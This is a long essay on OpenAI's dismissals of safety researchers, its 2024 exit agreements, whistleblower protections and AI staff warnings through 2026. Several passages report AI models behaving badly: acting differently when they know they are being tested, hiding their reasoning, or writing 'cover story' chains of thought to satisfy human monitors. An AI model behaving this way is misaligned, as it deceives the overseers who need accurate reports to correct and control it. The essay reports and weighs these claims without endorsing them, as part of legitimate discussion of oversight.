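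Unlike in the other two cases, the reason Wang describes for her dismissal has nothing to do with evaluators. But she was associated with a contentious safety proposal. The three credit her with coining the term "pacing" for a slowdown that would let safety work catch up. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies used the term in an open letter in July.

### The letter of 8 October

On 8 October the three published a joint letter to OpenAI's board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. These include nearly every internal body that could question the executives' decision.

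They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor how models reason, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also wanted staff to have clear procedures for this work. They wrote that the company's statements about the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to do things that had been an ordinary part of the job a week earlier. Employees no longer knew what they could discuss with outside experts.

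In the letter, they deny giving The Information, a technology news site, details of model designs in OpenAI's latest systems that make reasoning harder to monitor. They also deny dealing with outsiders beyond the scope of their jobs. They say OpenAI was writing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak believed he was within the rules when he communicated with evaluators to build trust. They also say that Balesni checked with his managers, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and had the support of executives and board members.

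### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's research leaders answered publicly on 9 October. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also said that the dismissals were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that the company is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

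OpenAI agreed with the letter about monitoring models' reasoning and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It gave no details of the violations, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private and that a public exchange would not resolve the dispute. It told NPR, in a report that KJZZ republished, that the three had broken policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. The company said the memo had gone to staff on 7 October, before the three posted on social media.

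The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI may have had clear general rules on confidential information while its practice for dealing with evaluators was still unsettled, and someone could have broken the rules while following the practice. But OpenAI's statement covers the three people together, so a reader can't tell whether the company accuses each of them of the same thing. The statement also relies on conduct that OpenAI has not described and that the three cannot rebut in public.

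### What has happened since

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from METR. In November OpenAI announced that it intended to carry out two assessments with METR, so that fear has not fully come true. The scope was narrower than METR wanted, and Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to the NPR report on KJZZ, METR declined to comment on the dismissals, so the public doesn't have METR's account of its conversations with Korbak.

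None of the three appears to have sued. In mid-November, California sued OpenAI over what it says were about 80 incidents of lost control, including the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". That accusation resembles what the three say about their dismissal, but the state could prove a poor safety culture without showing why OpenAI dismissed them. The case could help establish OpenAI's motive if the state obtains internal messages about how managers treated staff who raised concerns.

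### The dismissals of April 2024 and January 2026

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to work on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, citing The Information, reports that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

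Aschenbrenner gave his version on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June. He said he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security and had received a formal warning for it. He said the supposed leak was a document of safety ideas that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also said OpenAI told him that the memo was a reason he was dismissed rather than warned again. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

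Office politics is another possible explanation. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Aschenbrenner appears not to have signed the letter in which 95% of staff demanded Altman's return in November 2023. Leike, the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe and the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo appear not to have signed it either. Leike and Kokotajlo resigned, and no report suggests that OpenAI dismissed O'Keefe, so a missing signature is weak evidence of a motive for dismissal.

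The dismissal in January 2026 involved a different accusation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive who lost her job within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal identified the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

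In principle, a court could decide whether the discrimination took place without examining her safety concerns. In the cases of Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni, the disputed conduct is contact with outside researchers, which was also how they did their safety work. An email could be evidence of diligence or of a breach, depending on what it contained and who had approved it.

The pattern that Sayidali and colleagues see in these cases justifies a closer look at each one, but it does not show how any of them should be decided. Safety researchers raise concerns all the time as part of their job, so almost any who is dismissed will have raised one recently. Dismissals of people who never raised a concern also seldom make the news.

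### What evidence would settle the motive

Suspicious timing is often the only evidence outsiders have, and in October the timing was ambiguous. The dismissals came just after the accord and during a dispute about how readable the reasoning of OpenAI's models was. But OpenAI had also just had a leak about that subject, and many companies would respond by investigating the people who knew most about it, who were also likely to be the ones raising concerns.

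Mixed motives make these disputes harder still. A manager can discover a real breach and punish it more severely because the person has been a nuisance. Both sides could then describe the facts accurately and still disagree about the reason for the punishment. The rules on how much influence a report may have had on the punishment, and who must prove it, differ between states.

Most of the evidence that could answer these questions is in private hands:

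| Question | Evidence | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the rules allow at the time? | Dated policies on contact with evaluators, and any approvals from managers | OpenAI; perhaps the researchers |
| What did Korbak and Balesni share? | Their messages and the documents they sent | OpenAI, METR and other recipients |
| Was Wang's access an accident? | Her requests to IT, the mail logs and her message to the executive | OpenAI |
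| What started the investigation? | The first complaint or alert, and its date | OpenAI |
| Did others get the same treatment? | Outcomes for staff who broke the same rules but had raised no concerns | OpenAI |

The best evidence of motive would be how the investigation began and how OpenAI treated other employees who made the same mistakes. OpenAI's account would become more credible if the investigation began with a leak and covered everyone with access to the leaked material. The researchers' account would become more credible if it began when an executive complained about Korbak's warnings. If other employees had made the same mistakes and received only a warning, OpenAI would need to explain the difference, whether or not the three had broken a rule.

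Balesni has invited OpenAI to send the three its specific concerns in writing, which it could do without publishing them. The three addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which could also ask for the investigation file. An independent reviewer with access to that file could compare the alleged breaches with earlier cases and publish a conclusion without revealing trade secrets.

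## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 dispute over them

Korbak, Balesni and Wang publicly criticised OpenAI within days of losing their jobs. Until May 2024, the company's standard exit papers required anyone who left to promise never to criticise OpenAI, or risk losing equity (a stake in the company) that they had already earned.

Such a promise is called a non-disparagement agreement. It matters for reports of model deception because former employees can describe how executives handled a warning without fear of being fired. OpenAI's terms gave the company financial leverage over them after they left.

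### What a departing employee had to sign

OpenAI granted staff equity as units in a holding company, under contracts that included the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). A quarter of the units vested, or became the employee's to keep, on the first anniversary of the grant. The rest vested in equal monthly portions over the next three years, so someone who left two years after a grant kept half of it.

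Vox reported that staff tended to think of vested units as theirs for good, like salary already paid. But under a clause on page 51 of the agreement, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release, a document giving up legal claims against the company, or their units would fall to zero. The clause required a release in a form "acceptable to the Company" and did not mention a promise to stay silent.

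Employees learned what OpenAI considered acceptable only as they were leaving. OpenAI's (2024) exit letter to people who resigned repeated the 60-day condition, but the release became void unless the employee signed within seven days. When one person asked for another week to review it, OpenAI insisted on the seven days, according to emails that Vox saw. It told another person, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".

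The release went well beyond legal claims:

| Subject | What the employee accepted | What the employee could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | Make no disparaging or derogatory statement about OpenAI, its staff or its investors in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, with no end date | Obey court orders and use rights that the law does not let people sign away |
| Secrecy | Keep the terms confidential "now and forever" | Tell a lawyer, tax adviser, accountant or immediate family, and answer for any leak by them |
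| Legal claims | Give up existing claims against OpenAI, including claims over whistleblowing and retaliation | Bring claims that the law does not let people waive |
| Government agencies | Give up any money from a case that an agency brings on the employee's behalf | Give information to any state or federal agency and take part in its investigations |
| Disputes | Go to private arbitration, and pay damages and return the equity if OpenAI proves a breach | Ask a court for an injunction |

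In exchange, the employee received nothing beyond the units that had already vested. Companies usually offer severance in return for a promise of silence. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The ban on criticism covered true statements as well as false ones. A former researcher who said, accurately, that executives had ignored evidence of a model deceiving its testers could have broken the agreement. The secrecy clause made the resulting silence hard to detect. In its first report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Vox said that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. The secrecy clause itself covered only the agreement's terms, but anyone who explained that they could not criticise OpenAI would have disclosed one of them.

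### Keeping equity out of share sales

OpenAI was a private company, so former staff could not sell their units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organises. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI decided who could take part, how many units they could sell and at what price.

This let the company pressure former employees without cancelling their units. One former employee refused to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer. Vox found that OpenAI then sent him new documents that replaced the threat of cancellation with a warning that people who did not sign would be ineligible for future tender offers. He would have kept his units but might have been unable to sell them for years.

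The agreement also let OpenAI buy out a former employee's interest at fair market value whenever it chose. If OpenAI decided in good faith that someone's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, it could remove that person, cancel the units and demand the return of money already paid out. This power required one of several listed grounds, though Vox described it as covering anyone OpenAI dismissed. Still, a company could easily argue that a prominent critic was harming its interests.

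### Daniel Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in 2024, refused to sign. Asked on the forum LessWrong how much he had given up, he replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, counting the equity itself. TIME puts the amount at stake at about $2 million.

The two figures together imply that the family was worth roughly $2.35 million with the equity ($2 million divided by 0.85) and $350,000 without it. This calculation is rough because the estimates come from different sources and nobody could be sure what a private company's units would sell for.

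Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he did not yet know what he would want to say. By refusing the release, he kept the right to say that OpenAI was behaving irresponsibly, but the confidentiality terms he had signed on joining still barred him from publishing a confidential transcript that would prove it.

One commenter in the same discussion, who had signed several of OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, thought those were reasonable but found non-disparagement agreements "way more problematic". The distinction is fair, because a company has a legitimate interest in protecting information about its models and a much weaker one in controlling the opinions former employees express about its conduct.

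Kokotajlo may have lost nothing. OpenAI has since said that it never cancelled anyone's vested units, including those of people who refused to sign. But he could not have known that when he decided. Because signers had to keep the terms secret, departing staff could not easily find out from one another whether OpenAI ever carried out its threat. According to Vox, most of those who objected gave in.

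### Vox's reports and OpenAI's retreat, May 2024

Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the agreements on 17 May 2024, the same week Sutskever and Leike left. Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he was embarrassed, and that he "did not know this was happening" and should have known.

Altman said the company had already been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month, and he invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him. The offer was a weak remedy because the people with the most to fear from OpenAI had to approach its chief executive themselves, and it did not mention those who had refused to sign.

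On 22 May Vox published the documents. Altman had signed the 2023 equity agreement that contained the cancellation clause. Jason Kwon, then general counsel, had signed the exit letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Gizmodo took the papers as a sign that Altman had known about the terms.

Altman's signature is weaker evidence of that than it looks, because chief executives often sign long contracts drafted by lawyers, and this clause was deep inside one. Still, he signed as the person responsible for the contents. Kwon's position is harder to defend, because the condition is one plain sentence in a short letter. He told staff that the provision had existed since 2019, that the team had caught it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. Neither explanation accounts for the emails and revised papers that OpenAI sent to people who resisted.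 Someone at the company understood the threat well enough to change it when a lawyer became involved.

That same week, OpenAI went further than the apology in a memo to former employees, which CNBC saw on 23 May. The company promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised not to enforce non-disparagement terms or non-solicitation terms, which limit approaches to a company's staff or business partners. OpenAI told CNBC it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.

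The only people OpenAI did not release were those whose non-disparagement promise was mutual, meaning that the company had also agreed not to criticise them. It did not say how many people this covered. Mutual terms are usually negotiated individually, so the exception may well have applied to senior people, who would know most about how the company handles serious warnings.

Outsiders also struggled to check how many former employees had received the release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from that period, notes that few of the hundreds of former employees had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them. It borrows an idea from internet companies, some of which published a statement that they had never received a secret government demand for data, so that they could quietly delete it if one arrived. Former staff could similarly state that they were free to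 criticise OpenAI, and readers could draw inferences from who did not. But many people avoid public statements about a former employer for other reasons.

The memo also left the question of share sales unresolved. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. But the warning Vox had asked about depended on whether a person had signed, not on where they worked. Vox urged OpenAI to promise that it would not exclude anyone from sales for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

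### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, through a complaint from one or more anonymous whistleblowers, followed by a letter to the SEC's chair dated 1 July 2024. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that the letter urged the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. The Washington Post obtained both documents from a source in Congress, and the letter became public on 13 July.

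The main legal basis was Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule prohibits any action to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report.

A company can break the rule without silencing anybody. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality statement used in its internal investigations, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from contacting the agency. OpenAI's point that it had never taken back any equity would therefore not have been a complete defence.

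Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) reports two main allegations from the letter, that OpenAI's agreements prohibited staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them waive any whistleblower award. According to Whistleblower Network News, the letter also objected that the non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for disclosures to the SEC, and a fact sheet from the whistleblowers' lawyers cited other federal laws.

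The allegation of a ban does not fit the release that Vox published, which allowed employees to give information to any state or federal agency. The whistleblowers may have had other documents in mind, since Vox alone published three versions of the exit documents and staff signed a separate confidentiality agreement when they joined. An employee might also have missed the exemption, which was in a different clause from the ban on criticism.

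The allegation about awards has more support. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million, so a waiver can remove a large incentive to report. Under one clause of OpenAI's release, employees gave up any monetary recovery if an agency pursued claims on their behalf. Under another, they gave up only recovery from OpenAI itself. Because the SEC pays awards from its own fund, OpenAI could argue that the release did not waive them, but an employee reading it without a lawyer would probably have concluded that it did.

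In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over a similar waiver. Its separation agreements let departing employees report to agencies but required them to give up any whistleblower award.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm representing the whistleblowers, claims that the contracts blocked legitimate concerns about AI safety. That claim is broader than Rule 21F-17, which protects reports of possible securities law violations. A model that lies to its engineers does not break securities law, but such deception could become a matter for the SEC if the company told investors that its models were reliably honest while holding evidence that they were not.

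OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. It did not address the waiver of awards. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has campaigned on whistleblowing for decades, wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators.

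The complaint has no publicly known outcome. The SEC investigates in private and does not have to explain why it closes a case, so its silence is poor evidence about whether OpenAI broke the rule.

### Anthropic's severance terms

That summer people also began asking about Anthropic. Someone claimed online, based on private information that readers could not check, that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal the promise.

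Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, publicly confirmed part of this in July 2024. He said Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had come to see this as conflicting with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June, about two weeks after Vox's first report. He denied that Anthropic had ever tied the terms to vested equity.

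Someone who turned down Anthropic's severance offer gave up extra money, whereas someone who refused to sign OpenAI's release risked losing vested equity. Once someone has signed either agreement, though, the result for the public is much the same, because a former employee with something to report keeps quiet.

McCandlish also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. Read literally, the second promise did not cover criticism of, for example, the company's lobbying or its treatment of staff. People also had to guess whether Anthropic would agree that a particular complaint was about safety. OpenAI's release from one-sided promises was not limited to safety concerns, so it was more generous on this point.

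### Which limits still bind staff in 2026

Confidentiality obligations are the most important limit on disclosing evidence of deception. Staff accept them when they join and remain bound after they leave, and OpenAI's 2024 memo did not lift them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A former employee could therefore show a lawyer a transcript that suggests fraud. The act would not protect them for giving it to a journalist, or for giving an official a transcript that shows a danger but no suspected violation of law.

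California's SB 53 partly fills that gap by forbidding frontier developers to use contracts to stop covered employees from reporting certain catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It is less clear whether the ban helps someone who has already resigned. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also bar employers from making staff waive its protections.

Since 2022, California has prohibited separation agreements that stop workers from discussing workplace conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. Employers must also give workers at least five business days to consider an agreement, which OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have done. A company could still lawfully pay a departing researcher severance in exchange for not criticising a decision that was reckless but legal, such as releasing a model that had deceived its testers.

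Some parts of OpenAI's old release were probably unenforceable. It included a waiver of age-discrimination claims, but federal law requires that workers aged 40 or over get at least 21 days to consider such a waiver and receive something of value beyond what they are already owed. The release also mentioned non-compete clauses, nearly all of which are void in California. It is less certain whether OpenAI could have cancelled vested units. California bars employers from demanding a release in return for wages they owe, but it is debatable whether the units counted as wages, and no court appears to have ruled on OpenAI's clause. A public ruling was unlikely because signers had agreed to private arbitration.

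OpenAI restructured in October 2025, so the 2023 agreement may no longer govern its staff's equity. The promise not to cancel vested units doesn't help people who need cash. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who still could not freely sell his vested equity in the company, which he described as a "huge proportion of my net worth". Nothing suggests that OpenAI is using this restriction to keep him quiet, but anyone in that position stands to lose money if a public warning lowers the company's value.

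People who leave early may avoid that problem. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing left to gain from the company's valuation. He had stayed four months, and he said its equity takes six to start vesting. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he had a financial interest in the industry. OpenAI reportedly dropped its own six-month wait in December 2025 (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). A new recruit there who resigns over safety can now leave with some equity, but also has money at stake sooner.

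## The right-to-warn letter and public warnings by staff since

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce one-sided non-disparagement terms, a group of AI company staff asked the whole industry to go further. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) called for four commitments, one of which would let employees publish confidential information in some circumstances.

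Of the 13 people who signed the open letter, 11 worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, Time reported. Six signed anonymously, including all four current OpenAI employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

### The argument for a right to warn

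The signatories described no particular incident. They argued from who holds information about AI risks and who is free to share it:

1. AI companies know things that the public doesn't, such as what their systems can do, whether their protections are adequate and how likely different kinds of harm are.
2. They have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. The signatories did not expect every company to volunteer it, or specially designed forms of corporate governance to solve the problem.
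3. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, hardly anyone apart from people who work or have worked there can make them answer to the public.
4. Broad confidentiality agreements stop those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that may be failing to address them.
5. Ordinary whistleblower laws leave a gap because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated. Some of the signatories also feared retaliation.

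The second step is weaker than it was in 2024, because California now requires developers to report some incidents and several companies give outside evaluators access. The fourth step has hardly changed, because staff still sign confidentiality terms that apply after they leave. The third step depends on the public believing employees who speak up but can't show their evidence, and the warnings of 2026 tested whether the public would.

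### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to the following:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous process through which current and former staff can reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
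3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risks with the same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Staff should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should try it first. Until then, they keep their freedom to go to the public.

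No leading company appears to have adopted all four of the letter's principles. Companies have made the most progress on the first, which concerns non-disparagement agreements, but not because of the letter. OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement terms, and Anthropic says it began removing its own on 1 June, before the letter was published. OpenAI had also announced its Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter. VentureBeat described the committee as an attempt to address safety concerns on the company's own terms.

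OpenAI's rules now partly meet the letter's second and third principles, but reports to its anonymous line go only to the Compliance team, and staff cannot speak confidentially to its embedded evaluators. The signatories considered a process adequate only if it let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. OpenAI still has no such process, so the fourth principle would allow its staff to go public immediately.

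### Should staff be free to publish confidential evidence?

A company has good reason to resist the fourth principle. If an engineer concludes that a model writes false reasoning whenever a monitor is reading it, the transcripts supporting that conclusion may also reveal to an attacker how the monitor works, or to a competitor how the company trains its models. Nobody can take the transcripts back once they are online, even if the engineer turns out to be wrong.

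The signatories reply that staff should release no more than they need to. Often that would be very little, since an employee can say that a model falsified its records in 30 of 400 runs without describing how the company built the model. But outsiders have no reason to believe a bare number from a stranger. The details that would make a warning convincing are often the sensitive ones, so the more an employee holds back to protect the company, the easier the warning is to dismiss.

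An independent body could ease this conflict by examining the transcripts in private and publishing only its conclusion. The fourth principle is therefore much easier to defend at a company that has honoured the second. A company that refuses to give staff such a body has little ground to complain when they go to the press, although a leaked security weakness would do just as much harm.

A promise not to retaliate could also make deception harder to notice, because a company that cannot punish disclosures may let fewer people read raw chains of thought.

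Another objection is that the employee may have misread the evidence. The model may have made an honest mistake, or a badly configured test may have caused the misbehavior. Publishing too early can damage colleagues' reputations and make the next warning less credible. The requirement to use an adequate internal process first, if one exists, reduces this risk because colleagues can rerun the test and point out the error.

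The letter, however, sets no standard of proof. The federal law for government employees is a useful model. It protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not taken this to mean that staff must wait for a catastrophe. The fourth principle could sensibly have combined this test with a requirement of reasonable belief, which would protect an employee who made an honest mistake on decent evidence but not one who published a hunch.

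The right-to-warn letter's proposal would not settle when an internal process has "failed". If a safety team carefully reviews an engineer's transcripts and decides that the model was confused rather than deceptive, the engineer may sincerely believe that the process failed. The signatories did not explain how to tell a failed process from one that reached a conclusion the employee disagrees with. A published deadline for a reply and a right of appeal to someone outside management would at least give both sides something to check.

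### A petition that chief executives could sign

Staff began speaking out in much larger numbers in 2026. In February Axios (2026) reported that experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were warning about the dangers of their own technology, and that some had quit in protest. By the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their only request was for Washington to back work with other countries on tools, both technical and institutional, that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argued that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

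Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later and were not asking for a slowdown now. This helps explain why they included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and OpenAI's two most senior scientists, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed the statement.

According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, and its signatories disagreed about a good deal. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

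The people behind the 2024 letter had criticised their employers and asked them to give something up. The 2026 signatories addressed a government, often alongside their own bosses, and no company had to change anything, so employees took little risk by signing. The statement is good evidence that concern about the speed of AI development was widespread, but it doesn't show whether any particular model deceived anyone.

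### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of concealing anything. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that Anthropic would start skipping oversight steps as the race intensified, and he wanted companies to coordinate, perhaps on a temporary pause in improving their models.

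One of Coxon's claims concerns deception. He said that models know when researchers are testing them and take this into account in their answers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He described this as routine in his work, so it is first-hand testimony, but he named no model or test. Anthropic had also published similar findings about its own models, so his claim adds little beyond corroboration. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, made the same point under his own name that month, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026).

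Coxon's resignation made it easier for others to speak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. His statement deserves more weight than most because his job is to know how far along such a plan is. He also put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. This is a personal estimate that nobody can check, but the Financial Express later attributed a warning with the same figure to Anthropic itself.

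Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also spoke out that week, according to a New York Times article in The Irish Times. In 2024, every current OpenAI employee who signed the right-to-warn letter did so anonymously. Steele could say openly that companies needed to "slow down", perhaps because executives were saying much the same. Three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, for reasons they dispute.

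Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon quit. It aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. The coalition's aims go further than those of the 2024 letter, which was about the freedom to speak. Employees could, for instance, jointly refuse to work on a launch if the company had skipped a promised test. The coalition has no publicly known results so far.

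### David Robinson on OpenAI's culture

In October 2026 David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI. He knew the company's safety procedures better than most of the people who spoke out. He had worked there for more than three years, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models.

According to The Financial Express, he mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He argued that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also wanted "new science" for controlling AI systems that work on their own.

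Robinson has first-hand knowledge of how OpenAI prepared its launches, but his complaint is about how people work and does not depend on whether any model intended to deceive them. OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It did so several times in 2026, but mostly after something had gone wrong or a test had produced an alarming result, which is the habit Robinson objects to.

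### Axios's report on unreleased models

On November 24, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described arguments over whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

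Most of this is about what employees believe, and two dozen people are enough to make it credible that the disagreement exists. The deception claim is a different kind, because it describes how models behave. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning entirely or writing a "cover story" chain of thought to satisfy human monitors.

Mills does not name the model behind this claim or give the number of transcripts or the test conditions. Sources familiar with a debate may not have read the transcripts that started it, and several may be repeating one colleague's finding. The claim is plausible, because publicly reported tests have already shown models concealing what they do. But a reader can't tell whether researchers saw this a couple of times in a contrived test or daily in ordinary work.

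The two behaviours also need different evidence. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, anyone can see that the text is shorter. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra does this but denies that the model's thinking has moved into a hidden layer, according to Axios. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale called the lack of insight into models' reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". To show that a model wrote a cover story, researchers have to find a conflict between the text and other evidence, such as activity logs or signals inside the model. For an unreleased model, only staff or evaluators with deep access could do this.

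The companies did not deny the claim in their replies to Mills. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even if that hurt the company. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the next year, according to International Business Times UK. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in premarket trading that day, although other news may have caused the drop.

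None of these public warnings appears to have included a transcript or log of a model deceiving its developers. The best public evidence of deception still comes from METR's catalogue, Apollo's tests and the companies' own system cards. This would not have surprised the 2024 signatories, since confidentiality obligations make it much riskier for staff to disclose evidence than to describe their fears.

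### Did any of the warnings change what a company did?

Former employees' resistance had its clearest effect before the right-to-warn letter, when OpenAI changed its exit agreements within days of Vox's first report. Vox had documents signed by executives, and OpenAI could fix the problem by giving up a contract term. It is much harder to link the public warnings that staff made afterward to what companies did.

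The 2026 petition, which had about a thousand signatures, asked nothing of the companies, so their endorsements are the main documented response. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said at the end of July that he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed down in August, giving as its reason that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold.

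There is a stronger case that Coxon's resignation influenced the companies. Over the next four days, staff were urging executives at several companies to pause, according to The Irish Times. Four days after the resignation, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and Anthropic granted outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026). Altman told OpenAI employees that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

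Amodei gave other reasons. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and his first concern was that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. Mint reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Coxon's posts directly. The resignation probably affected when Anthropic acted and perhaps how far it went, but no public document shows that Anthropic would otherwise have kept the evaluators out.

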